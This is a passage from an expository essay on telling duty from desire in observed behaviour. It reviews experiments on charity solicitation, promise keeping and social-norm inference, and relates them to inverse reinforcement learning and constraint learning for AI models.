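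The hospital's flyer lowered the share of households that opened the door by 4.0 percentage points overall. This implies a drop of about 11.6 points among households that noticed the flyer, which corresponds to an average dislike of the visit of roughly $2.90. The cost of refusing is higher than this average because some households welcomed the visit.

The sizes of small gifts also affect the estimate, because social pressure makes people bunch at $10. This probably explains much of why the estimated cost of refusing is lower for the hurricane centre, at $1.44, than for the hospital, even though door-opening fell by similar amounts for both. People may also give $10 because it is a single banknote, but the researchers got similar, less precise estimates when they ignored the bunching. Other assumptions about how altruism varies across households give costs of refusing the hospital from $2.42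 to $5.00. Leaving social pressure out of the model made its weighted error more than four times as large.

### What the visits did for the donors

A learner trained only on what happened at the door would need a fixed reference point for its rewards, like the one the analyst chose for Marta's engines. The natural choice is to give refusing a reward of 0. For the person with an altruism of 14, giving $10 is worth $3.05 more than refusing, so the learner would value the visit at +$3.05, although she would have paid 70 cents to avoid it. With refusing fixed at 0, no visit could count as harmful, and the learner's estimates would favour the hospital sending more collectors.

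DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that only about 52% of donors to either charity were better off for the visit. Around 75% of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but some of them gave so much more than they wanted to that they would have preferred to be out. Most people who opened the door gave nothing and felt the full discomfort of refusing. The hospital's visits did more harm because people liked the hospital better and found it harder to refuse. Averaged over every household the collectors tried, including those where nobody answered, a visit for the hospital lowered welfare by $1.10 and a visit for the hurricane centre lowered it by $0.44, though the second figure isn't clearly different from zero.

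These loss figures exclude the good that the money does. After paying the collectors, the hospital kept about 24 cents per household, so each dollar it kept would have to do more than $4.50 worth of good to make up for the households' losses. The tick-box flyer would halve the loss to $0.56. In the model's predictions, the hospital would also end up with slightly more money, because collectors could skip the ticked doors and willing donors would still stay home.

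None of this shows that people generally give to charity reluctantly. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that people who refuse a collector, or give only under pressure, probably support other charities for other reasons.

### Walking round the bell-ringer

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, studied avoidance at a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. Salvation Army volunteers rang bells at one or both of the store's main entrances. In half the sessions they said nothing to shoppers and avoided eye contact, and in the other half they looked at shoppers and said "please give today".

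With a bell-ringer at one entrance, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55% and the money given by 69%. It also cut the number of people using that entrance by about a third, compared with when the bell-ringer was silent. Because donations still rose, Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of those who went elsewhere would have given nothing and were avoiding the discomfort of saying no.

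The researchers overlooked a side door by the recycling area and did not count the people who used it, so they inferred most of the avoidance from missing traffic at the main entrances. They returned in 2013 and counted shoppers on four days without bell-ringers. Traffic in the matching time slots was stable, which makes it unlikely that the spoken requests had happened to fall at quiet times. They also cite a 2015 replication in Anchorage, Alaska, where men sold $1 buttons for a kidney charity outside a shop with only two doors. Shoppers again avoided the request, though less often. They did so when the temperature was just above freezing, but not in severe cold, when walking to the other door was more unpleasant.

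Andreoni and colleagues explain avoidance differently from the Chicago study. They propose that a direct request arouses empathy, which tempts people to give more than they had planned or makes them feel guilty for refusing. A shopper who expects this may use another door, much as a dieter avoids cake. They accept that the Chicago model could also explain their results if a spoken request exerts more pressure than a bell.

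The two explanations can differ over what is good for the donor. If pressure is simply unpleasant, she is better off avoiding it. If the request changes what she wants, someone has to decide whether to go by her wishes in the car park or in front of the bell-ringer. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that, if people's wishes change in this way, their estimates describe what people want when they read the flyer. Giving those wishes priority over the ones people have at the door is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and door-opening rates can't justify it.

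The cost of saying no also varies greatly between the studies. Andreoni and colleagues reason that if a shopper is undecided between passing the bell-ringer and walking an extra 70 feet, refusing must cost about as much as the detour, which they value at 8 cents at local wages. The Chicago figure for the hospital is nearly fifty times as high. Refusing someone on your own doorstep may well be harder than walking past a bell-ringer, but the methods differ too, and I wouldn't apply either figure to a new setting. Andreoni and colleagues could not clearly tell whether their own campaign raised or lowered welfare overall.

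### Where a felt duty would show up

Social pressure resembles the fear of a penalty more than it resembles duty, since it comes from facing the person who asks. Nadia's own sense of duty could lead her either to avoid the student or to wait in for him:

| Why Nadia gives | If she knows he is coming | If she misses him |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the hospital to have the money | Stays in | Sends a cheque |
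| She can't bear to refuse someone at her door | Avoids him | Sends nothing |
| She thinks she owes the hospital for treating her son | Stays in | Sends a cheque |
| She thinks she ought to give if somebody asks | May avoid him | Sends nothing |

The Chicago model has no separate term for duty. If Nadia feels indebted for her son's treatment, she will stay in and may give more than $10, and the model will give her a high $a$. If she feels bound to give only when asked, her guilt at refusing will count towards $S$. Her response to the flyer can therefore show whether she welcomes the request, but not whether she gives out of duty.

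People can have reason to avoid a request even without an audience. Lin, Schaumberg and Reich (2016), in *Sidestepping the rock and the hard place*, conclude that people avoid requests for help partly because they expect to reproach themselves for refusing, whether or not that feeling would have been strong enough to make them say yes. Some of the households that ticked the box may have been avoiding self-reproach more than the student.

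Further tests could separate the rows. The hospital could write to Nadia that she owes it nothing, although it could still use the money. This would end the debt for her son's treatment without changing her concern for the hospital. To separate pressure from a duty to give when asked, the student could make his request, hand her an unmarked envelope and leave. Nobody would know whether she posted it, so the pressure would end when she closed the door, but any duty created by his request would remain.

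An assistant that knew Nadia felt bound to give only when asked might tick the box for her. That could suit her, just as Omar might sensibly make fewer promises if each were a burden. But she may think it shabby to hide from a collector, and then ticking the box would spare her the conversation but leave her feeling that she had done wrong. The Chicago researchers could not tell which households felt an obligation, or when it began. Experimenters have more control when they have people make a promise.

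## Why people keep promises

Suppose Omar has promised Lise a lift at six. He may go because she expects him, or because he promised. The first motive is a concern about Lise's state of mind. Omar would feel it just as strongly if his brother had told her to expect the lift, so it is a desire. The second is an agent-relative duty, because it depends on the promise being his. The two motives are rarely distinguishable from ordinary behaviour, since a promise usually also leads the other person to expect that it will be kept.

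The waiver test doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts either. When Lise tells Omar he needn't come, she ends his duty, but she probably also stops expecting him. Economists have found other ways to separate the accounts in the laboratory. They call the first the expectation-based explanation of promise keeping and the second the commitment-based one.

### Messages in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, started from *guilt aversion*, the idea that people feel guilty when they give others less than they think those others expect. Their participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game once, in anonymous pairs. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. B then either took $14 and left A with nothing, or rolled a die. Rolling gave B $10 whatever the result, and gave A $12 unless the die showed a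 one, in which case A got nothing. An A who ended up with nothing therefore couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

A roll is worth $10 to A on average. If B thinks that A puts the probability of a roll at $\tau$, B thinks that A expects $10\tau$ dollars. Rolling gives B a utility of 10, and not rolling gives

$$U(\text{don't roll}) = 14 - \gamma \cdot 10\tau$$

where $\gamma$ is B's sensitivity to guilt. With a $\gamma$ of 0.6, B takes the money if she thinks A is 50% confident of a roll (a utility of 11) but rolls if she thinks A is 80% confident (9.2). A promise could therefore change what B does just by making A more confident, even if B cares nothing about promises as such.

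When staying out paid each player $5, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44% to 67% if B could first send A a written message. When staying out paid each player $7, it rose from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent some other message or none. Messages from A to B had no such effect. Charness and Dufwenberg also paid the Bs for guessing how likely the As had thought a roll was. In the $5 version with messages from B, those who rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who didn't guessed 45%.

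These guesses fit guilt aversion, but they may be a result of B's decision rather than a cause. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that A expects it. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that they can't rule this out. Bs who promised also guessed only slightly higher than the others (63% against 55%), yet they rolled more often by 46 percentage points. The question may explain part of this mismatch, because it asked about As in general and not about the one who had read B's promise. Bs who already meant to roll may also have been more likely to promise.

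One comparison counted against the rival idea that people simply dislike lying. Among Bs with the same guess, those who could send messages were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive them. But if a B's guess partly results from her decision, comparing Bs with equal guesses would also hide the effect of a promise.

One follow-up, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to see whether people had kept their promises for the sake of an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which made that explanation less likely. In another, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let B send only a bare promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they had without messages. The researchers took this mainly as support for guilt aversion. Someone who favours the commitment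 explanation could reply that sending a ready-made sentence hardly feels like giving one's word.

### Somebody else's promise

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) pointed out that the promise and the expectation had always changed together in the earlier game, and designed an experiment to separate them. The participants were 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds and never met the same person twice.

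Each round began with a short typed chat between two students, neither of whom knew who would later decide. The computer then made one of them the "dictator", who chose between keeping €14 and rolling a die. The roll had the same terms as before: the dictator got €10 and the recipient had a five-in-six chance of €12. In 79% of cases a student had promised in the chat to roll.

Before the decision, the computer paired half the dictators with a new recipient from another chat. The dictators knew whether they had been switched, but the recipients knew only that there was a 50% chance of it. A switched dictator could read her new recipient's earlier chat, and nearly all of them did. She might find that the recipient was counting on a roll because another dictator had promised one. That recipient would expect the same as if no switch had taken place, but she had not promised this person anything.

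The table covers dictators who had promised their original partner that they would roll. The last column gives their estimate, from 0 to 1, of how confident the recipient was.

| Who had promised this recipient a roll | Decisions | Dictator rolled | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator herself | 309 | 73% | 0.80 |
| Someone else | 238 | 54% | 0.76 |
| Nobody | 56 | 52% | 0.62 |

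Dictators rolled much more often when they had made a promise themselves, although their own promise hardly changed their estimates of what the recipient expected. A stranger's promise raised those estimates but had almost no effect on how often they rolled. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep a promise for its own sake.

Vanberg compared the averages of six sessions, and the p-value of 0.03 for the drop from 73% to 54% means that the drop appeared in all six. Six sessions are too few to rule out a real difference between the estimates of 0.80 and 0.76. Still, a gap of 0.04 can hardly explain a fall of 19 points when the larger gap between the last two rows goes with a fall of only 2 points.

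Dictators might also have rolled more for their own partners because they had chatted with them and liked them. The students who made no promise provide a rough check. They rolled 52% of the time for the partner they had chatted with and 54% of the time for a new one with a promise from someone else, so chatting alone doesn't seem to have helped. (Their chats may have been less friendly, of course.)

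But the switch did not rule out one version of the expectation-based explanation. Omar may mind disappointing only hopes he raised himself. If so, a switched dictator would have had nothing to feel guilty about, because she hadn't raised her new recipient's hopes. Testing this version requires an experiment that changes the expectations without changing the promise.

### The same promise with lower hopes

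In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) ran such an experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles. The dictator wrote to the recipient, who could then end the game with $2 for each of them or continue. If the recipient continued, one of two devices, picked at random, determined whether the dictator could pay the recipient anything. The reliable device gave her a five-in-six chance of being able to pay, and the unreliable one gave her a one-in-six chance. Both players learned which device was in use, but at first only the dictator learned whether she could pay. If she could, she chose to give $0, $3, $6, $9 or $12, and each $3 cost her $1.

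A dictator who was able to pay might therefore face a recipient who expected a lot or one who expected very little. Her promise was the same in both cases because she had made it before anyone knew which device would be used. Recipients learned at the end of the round whether she had been able to pay, so under either device she couldn't blame bad luck if she had chosen not to.

Dictators who had made a promise thought recipients expected $7.18 on average under the reliable device and $1.28 under the unreliable one. They gave $7.08 and $6.48 respectively. This difference in giving is statistically significant but small compared with the fall of nearly $6 in expectations. Dictators who had made no promise gave about the same under both devices.

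Ederer and Stremitzer explain this with *conditional guilt aversion*, in which a promise switches on the concern about expectations. If $g$ is the gift in dollars and $E$ is what the dictator thinks the recipient expects, her utility is

$$U(g) = 14 - \frac{g}{3} - \mu\,\frac{\gamma}{k}\,\max(0,\ E - g)^k$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if she made a promise and 0 if she didn't, $\gamma$ is again her sensitivity to guilt, and $k$ sets how steeply guilt grows with the shortfall. They fitted a version of the model to 104 dictators who had played both with and without a promise, and estimated that slightly more than half of them were guilt-averse.

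The evidence that making a promise causes people to respond more to expectations is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter. In a regression that compared each person with herself, the unreliable device lowered gifts by about 59 cents after a promise, 30 cents after other talk and 26 cents after silence. Only the figures for promises and silence differ significantly from each other. The researchers add that people who choose to make promises may already be more sensitive to expectations.

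Guilt of this kind also can't explain most of the giving. Under the unreliable device, the guilt term vanishes once the gift reaches $1.28. The smallest gift available was $3, and dictators who had promised gave more than twice that minimum. Some of this was ordinary generosity, since dictators who made no promise gave about $4.56 on average across the two devices. Promisers gave $2.16 more, which Ederer and Stremitzer attribute to a mixture of commitment, guilt over expectations and differences between people who promise and people who don't. They also note that a dictator might feel guilty about disappointing a recipient who expected her to keep her word *if she could*. The device need not change that expectation, so some of what looks like commitment could be this second kind of guilt.

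Both motives can be real, because each experiment removed a different one. If Omar hears that Lise has given up on him and expects to walk, he may be slightly less likely to go but still more likely than if he had never promised.

### Changing both at once

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, tried to measure both motives in one experiment, with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's game but announced, after the chat, that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients with a promise were more confident when a switch was unlikely, as the researchers had intended. These are the shares of dictators who rolled, among those who had promised their original partner that they would:

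| Who had promised this recipient a roll | Switch unlikely (higher expectations) | Switch likely (lower expectations) |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator herself | 51% | 58% |
| Someone else | 47% | 28% |

Higher expectations didn't make dictators keep their own promises more often. Dictators honoured their own promises more often than someone else's when a switch was likely (58% against 28%) but not when it was unlikely, and this difference appeared only in the last four of the eight rounds. Expectations did seem to matter to dictators whose recipient held someone else's promise, contrary to both Vanberg's results and the conditional model.

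The Rome experiment is weak evidence against Ederer and Stremitzer, because it changed expectations much less than the Los Angeles experiment did. Dictators who kept their partner estimated the recipient's confidence at 0.80 or 0.65. That difference was worth 1.5 in the game's currency, compared with nearly 6 in Los Angeles. If the effect shrank in proportion, it would be about one percentage point, which is too small to detect in six sessions.

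People may also differ in which motive moves them. In a later experiment with a similar game, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (*Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, 2024) found evidence that men are more averse to guilt and that moral commitment drives more of women's behaviour. A learner that fitted one reward function to everybody would average over such differences.

Promises also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports two experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In the first, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4 they had received, though breaking it had no foreseeable consequences for them. In a control group who were free to return money but had made no promise, 22% did so. In the second, 54% kept a promise to post a stamped card within a week, as did 52% of a group who agreed to post it without using the word "promise".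 The word itself seems to add little once someone has agreed to do something. However, the experiments couldn't separate the effects of commitment and expectations, because agreeing to do something creates both.

Together, the experiments support an effect of a person's own promise more strongly than an effect of expectations. The promise had a large effect in Jena and an uneven one in Rome. Expectations had a small effect on promise keeping in Los Angeles and no detectable effect in Rome.

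### What a reward model would need

Suppose an IRL learner has to explain the dictators' choices in Jena. It could write the reward for rolling, relative to keeping the money, as

$$b + c\,P + h\,\tau$$

$b$ covers the payoffs to both players, $P$ is 1 if the dictator promised this recipient a roll and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the dictator's estimate of the recipient's confidence. If the learner's data include only the first and last rows of Vanberg's table, $P$ and $\tau$ rise together, as they do in ordinary life. The learner can then fit the rise from 52% to 73% perfectly with either the promise alone ($h = 0$) or the estimate alone ($c = 0$).

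The two versions make different predictions for the middle row, where someone else had made the recipient a promise. Under the Boltzmann rule, the version with only expectations predicts that dictators will roll 69% of the time, and the version with only the promise predicts 52%. The dictators rolled 54% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 1, a fit to all three rows gives the dictator's own promise a value of about 0.8 and the rise in estimated confidence from 0.62 to 0.76 a value of about 0.1.

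The experiment in Los Angeles shows why the learner shouldn't drop $\tau$ altogether. If making a promise is what makes people care about expectations, the model also needs an interaction term, $P \times \tau$. It needs the payoffs too, because 51% of dictators rolled in a version of Vanberg's game with no messages, although rolling cost them €4.

Each of these features requires different data. The outcome shows the payoffs, and a record of past conversations shows the promises. The expectation is harder to observe because the relevant feature is Omar's belief about Lise's belief. The experimenters paid people to report such beliefs, but an assistant watching Omar drive would have to guess them.

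Other motives would need their own features. Grubiak (2025) discusses concern about harming someone who relied on the promise and the wish not to look like a promise breaker. An excuse can weaken several of these motives at once, so a learner couldn't tell which one had influenced Omar just by seeing him break his word when he had a good excuse.

### What sets off the guilt

A Humean can accept all these results by treating the $c$ in the learner's formula as a penalty Omar incurs when he breaks his word. Vanberg similarly says that people may well keep promises to avoid feeling guilty. The two explanations differ over whether people feel guilty because the outcome falls short of what the other person thought would happen or because they failed to do what they were obliged to do.

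Ederer and Stremitzer note a philosophical objection to treating guilt as the basic motive: Omar's guilt, like Ines's, depends on his already thinking he would be doing wrong. On that view, $\gamma$ partly measures how seriously he takes the wrong. Every choice in these games would be the same if $\gamma$ instead measured only how much he dislikes the feeling.

The switching experiment rules out one simple kind of desire, a dislike of acting against one's own words. If that were dictators' only motive, those who had said "I'll roll" should have rolled more often than others even after a switch, but in Jena they didn't. Their promise affected only how they treated the person who had received it, as one would expect of a duty owed to a particular person.

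None of these games allowed the recipient to release the dictator from a promise, but an experimenter could let some recipients write "you needn't roll, though I'd still like the money" before the dictator decides. Dictators who keep promises out of duty should then roll about as often as those who had promised this recipient nothing. Those who take pride in always doing what they said they would do should roll as often as they would without the waiver. The waiver would also lower expectations, but if the Los Angeles results are a guide, that would explain only a small part of any fall in rolling.

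## How people infer norms from a tray or a piece of litter

The students in Jena knew what they had promised and to whom, but a visitor to an unfamiliar place has no record of what people there have promised. Many of the duties those people act on come from *social norms*, the rules that members of a group expect one another to follow. No single person can waive these duties, as with saving water in a drought. Because a norm applies to many people at once, an observer can learn about it by comparing how they behave.

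*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a customer carry a tray across the room to a return station. The customer may like returning trays, or may be following a norm. Tan and Ong propose that people tell these apart by assuming that everyone in a place shares its norms, while desires vary from person to person. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) builds a learning algorithm on the same assumption.

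### Counting trays

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the visitor starts out 20% confident that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays. One customer in five likes returning trays and always does. Three-quarters of the others return theirs only if there is a norm, and the rest never do. A norm therefore raises the share of customers who return their trays from 20% to 80%.

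By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds that a norm exists by the ratio of how likely the observation is with the norm to how likely it is without it. Each customer who returns a tray multiplies those odds by 4.

| What the visitor has seen | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first customer likes returning trays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The first customer returns his tray | 50% | 63% |
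| Two more customers do the same | 94% | 29% |
| Ten customers in all have done it | over 99.9% | 25% |

The first tray is evidence for both explanations, but the later trays are evidence only for the norm, because they belong to other people and the visitor can't infer his tastes from theirs. As the norm becomes a more likely explanation of what he did, the visitor has less reason to think that he enjoyed it.

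Watching the same man return his tray on ten different days would not have this effect. If he either always returns it or never does, the probability of a norm stays at 50% after the first day. Observing Hanna's Sundays for another ten years would have been uninformative for much the same reason.

A few exceptions do little to weaken the case for a norm. Each customer who leaves a tray divides the odds of a norm by 4, so if eight customers return their trays and two don't, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favour.

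A rebuke is also evidence of a norm. If the first customer leaves his tray, the probability of a norm falls from 20% to 6%. Suppose another customer then tells him off. If there is a norm, perhaps 20% of abandoned trays lead to a rebuke, but only 2% do if there isn't, since somebody may just want a clear table. The rebuke multiplies the odds of a norm by 10 and raises its probability to 38%, which is higher than the 20% before he left the tray.

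### Bailey's tray and Avery's paper

To test whether people reason in this way, Tan and Ong showed two short illustrated stories to 200 American participants online. Each story has an *actor*, who may or may not comply with a possible norm, and a *judge*, who sees what the actor does and may or may not enforce the norm.

- Tray: Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray behind. Casey has been watching, unknown to Bailey, and can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing.
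- Litter: Avery is walking along a city street and drops some crumpled paper. Darcy, whom Avery hasn't noticed, can ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing.

All the participants read both stories. For each one, the researchers assigned them at random to one of five sets of questions.

| Condition | What participants judged | Participants (tray / litter) |
|---|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm was, what the actor and judge wanted, and what they would want with or without the norm | 51 / 49 |
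| B | What the two would do, given what they wanted | 24 / 25 |
| C | What they would do, given that the norm did or didn't exist | 25 / 25 |
| D | What they would do, given both | 51 / 50 |
| E | How likely the norm and the desires were, given what the two did | 49 / 51 |

Tan and Ong used the answers in conditions A to D to set the probabilities in several models of how people explain behaviour. They then used each model to calculate what an observer should conclude from the characters' actions, and compared the results with the answers in condition E.

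They were mainly interested in three models:

- Fully connected: norms change what people want, and norms and desires both affect actions directly. Bailey might come to want the tray returned because of the norm, or might return it because of the norm without wanting to.
- Joint effect: norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change what people want. Tan and Ong link this roughly to the Kantian distinction between duty and desire.
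- Desire mediation: norms affect actions only by changing what people want. Tan and Ong link this to the Humean view that only desires move people to act.

These are models of how ordinary people understand one another, so the results couldn't show whether Kant or Hume was right about what motivates Bailey. Tan and Ong also tried two cut-down models, one without norms and one without desires. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average judgements in condition E.

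| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

### Why Tan and Ong favour the first model

The study's best evidence for the fully connected model comes from conditions A and D. In condition A, participants' estimates of what the characters wanted depended on whether the norm existed, which contradicts the joint-effect model. In condition D, participants expected the norm to affect what the characters did even when their desires stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation. Both findings held for both stories. However, the same participants answered both with and without the norm, and the contrast may have led them to think the norm should make a difference.

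The tray correlations give little support to the fully connected model. In the tray story, it came last of the three main models and did no better than a model without norms. Averaged over the tray and litter stories, its correlation is only slightly higher than the joint-effect model's (0.939 versus 0.931).

Tan and Ong offer two explanations for the tray result. Participants varied widely in how much influence they gave to norms, so the averages may combine the judgements of people who used different models. Many participants were also certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, which left little room for their confidence to rise. In the cafeteria example, the confidence of a visitor who starts out 95% sure of a norm rises only to 99% after seeing one customer return a tray, but falls to 83% after seeing one customer leave a tray.

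The litter story separates the models better, perhaps because a prohibition tends to oppose what people want. If Bailey wants to return the tray and a norm requires it, both favour the same action, so it is hard to tell whether the norm has any influence of its own. A norm against littering, by contrast, conflicts with Avery's desire if Avery wants to get rid of the paper.

Suppose such a norm halves the share of people who want to drop their paper, and also halves the chance that someone who wants to drop it will do so. The norm then makes Avery a quarter as likely to litter, so an observer who was 80% confident of the norm should be only 50% confident after Avery litters. A model that includes only one of the two effects gives 67%. The actual results showed a similar pattern. All three models overestimated participants' confidence in the norm after the littering, the fully connected model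 by the least, the joint-effect model by more, and desire mediation by the most.

This explanation remains a conjecture, because the experiment included only one obligation and one prohibition, and the stories differed in other ways.

### When a whole group does the same thing

Tan and Ong's stories had only one actor each, so they couldn't show whether people become more confident of a norm as more strangers act alike. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied how many actors behaved alike. In three experiments with 32 participants each, they showed animations of five identical cartoon characters. In the last two experiments, four of the characters moved one after another towards a bottom corner of the screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. The fifth never showed whether it would move straight or jump. Participants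 judged how likely the group was to have a norm of moving in a straight line, before and after they saw the four move.

Before the movements, participants thought a norm was about as likely as not. In the third experiment, they also judged how likely it was that the fifth character *wanted* to move in a straight line. These were the average judgements afterwards:

| Characters that moved in a straight line | Probability of a norm | Probability that the fifth character wanted to |
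|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 32% | 55% |
| 2 of 4 | 57% | 62% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 68% |
| 4 of 4 | 85% | 74% |

Participants' judgements about the norm rose with the number of characters that moved alike, as expected if people pool evidence across a group. Duan and colleagues also compared the three main models from the earlier study. The joint-effect model predicted the judgements about the norm best, ahead of the fully connected model. They suggest that seeing a whole group makes it easier to separate norms from desires. They also point out that the norm was new to participants, whereas the rule against littering is familiar, and people may long ago have come to want what it requires.

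The last column casts doubt on whether participants fully separated norms from desires. If each character's desires were its own and unaffected by the norm, the other four characters' movements would not indicate what the fifth one wanted. Yet the average estimate rose from 55% to 74%. Participants may have thought that the norm had shaped the fifth character's desires, or that members of the group had similar tastes.

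### What a rebuke reveals about the person who gives it

In the cafeteria example, a rebuke multiplied the odds of a norm by 10. That figure depends on what the visitor thinks of the person who gave the rebuke. If the visitor thinks that person quarrels with everyone, the rebuke is no evidence of a norm, and the probability stays at 6%.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, tested how people handle this problem. American adults on an online platform read about invented societies with unfamiliar customs. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was, and they rated Paji's concern for justice, bias for or against Tudo, and selfishness. They did this before they knew Paji's response, and again after imagining each of the three possible responses.

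The first study (358 participants) varied what people knew beforehand about the act or about the authority's concern for justice. The second (535) also varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor, and the third (361) varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing.

In the first study, participants who knew nothing about the act but believed the authority cared about justice rated the act 1.28 points more wrong on a seven-point scale when it was punished than when it was not. The effect was 0.59 points smaller for participants who also knew nothing about the act but had read that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed the act was harmless instead thought the authority less just and more biased if it punished the act.

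Radkani and colleagues explain these judgements with a model in which observers carry out a kind of IRL on the authority. The observer assumes that the authority weighs three things:

- the harm to the target, with a weight that reflects bias
- whether the punishment is proportionate to the wrong, with a weight that reflects concern for justice
- the authority's own gain or loss, with a weight that reflects selfishness

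The authority then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The observer uses that choice to jointly infer all three weights and how wrong the act was.

The researchers fitted the model to five of the six stories in the first study and used it to predict the sixth, repeating this for each story. The average correlations with participants' final ratings were 0.99 for wrongness, 0.90 for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.63 for selfishness. Final ratings partly reflect what participants believed at the start, so predicting how much the ratings changed is a harder test, and the table gives those results. The last two columns use only what the models had learned from the first study. The simpler models use the consequences of the punishment to predict each rating separately.

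| Change in rating of | Full model, first study | Full model, second and third studies | Better of two simpler models, second and third studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The low figure for selfishness in the first study is unsurprising, because the authority there had nothing to gain or lose by punishing. The full model did better than the simpler ones, even though the researchers had fitted those to each rating separately. This is good evidence that people infer rules and motives together, at least when they read short stories about imaginary societies. The study didn't test whether participants would then follow the rules they had inferred.

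Joint inference also means that seeing more punishments won't always bring observers into agreement. In a fourth study, three groups of just over 50 people read about four harsh punishments for daxing. Beforehand, the first group had learned that daxing was harmful, the second that the authority was just, and the third that daxing was harmless. Afterwards, the first two groups' average ratings of daxing's wrongness were almost identical. The third group still rated daxing 2 points less wrong than the first group did, and rated the authority about 1.7 points less just.

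### Shared tastes and private duties

Pooling works only if tastes differ more than norms do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the cafeteria has no norm but 80% of its customers happen to like returning their trays. They would then return exactly as many trays as they would under a norm. After ten trays the visitor has ruled out nearly everything else, but a norm is only ten times as likely as a shared taste, as it was at the start. The probability of a norm is 91%, and another hundred trays wouldn't raise it.

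A rebuke would be stronger evidence of a norm, though people who like clean tables may also complain about other people's trays. If they do so half as often as people enforcing a norm would, a rebuke raises the probability of a norm only to 95%.

People sometimes mistake a common taste for a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it wasn't allowed.

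An observer can make a similar mistake about things people rarely do. Few people pick their noses or sing an aria at the dinner table, but as *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* points out, only nose-picking is culturally prohibited. Without a rebuke or an explanation, an observer can't tell which act breaks a rule just from seeing that both are rare.

The observer also has to decide which people to group together. Suppose five locals return their trays and five tourists don't. Pooling all ten customers leaves the probability of a norm at 20%, but considering the locals alone makes the odds 256 to 1 in favour of a norm among locals. In an experiment with 480 adults, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* found that people use both statistical evidence and knowledge of social categories to work out whom a new rule covers.

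Correctly inferring that a norm exists doesn't establish why any particular person complies with it. After ten trays there is still a 25% chance that the first customer likes returning his. If he doesn't, he may think he ought to return it, or he may be afraid of a scolding. In Tan and Ong's model, the direct link from norms to actions can represent either motive, so the model doesn't separate duty from fear. An observer would learn more about his motive by seeing what he does in an empty cafeteria.

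Many duties aren't shared. By observing how other daughters spend their Sundays, a learner might discover a norm that children visit their parents, but not whether Hanna's father has released her. Omar's duty to drive Lise is even harder to find by pooling people's behaviour, because only he promised her a lift. If ten other drivers pass her house at six without stopping, a learner that treats shared behaviour as norms and everything else as desire will conclude that Omar likes driving Lise. It could do better by comparing him with other people who have promised somebody a lift, but it would need to know who had promised what.

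## Learning obligations as constraints on a reward

People often seem to treat a duty as a limit on what they may do, whatever they would gain by ignoring it. Nozick's side constraints have this structure, and the designer of Hanna's assistant could have used it too. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have built learners that infer such limits from behaviour and keep them separate from the reward, an approach called *inverse constraint learning*. It looks like a natural way to separate duty from desire, provided that we can tell from behaviour whether a motive belongs among the constraints or in the reward.

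### A limit or a price

In an invented example, Samira delivers parcels and has agreed with her employer to get a signature for each one, though she may leave up to 10% on the doorstep without one. Skipping a signature saves her a wait, which is worth 2 to her. If she always does what is best for her within the agreement, she skips exactly 10%.

This is a small *constrained decision problem*. An ordinary decision problem has states, actions, a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A constrained one adds a cost function $c$, which marks the behaviour to be limited, and a threshold $b$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

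$$\max_\pi\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

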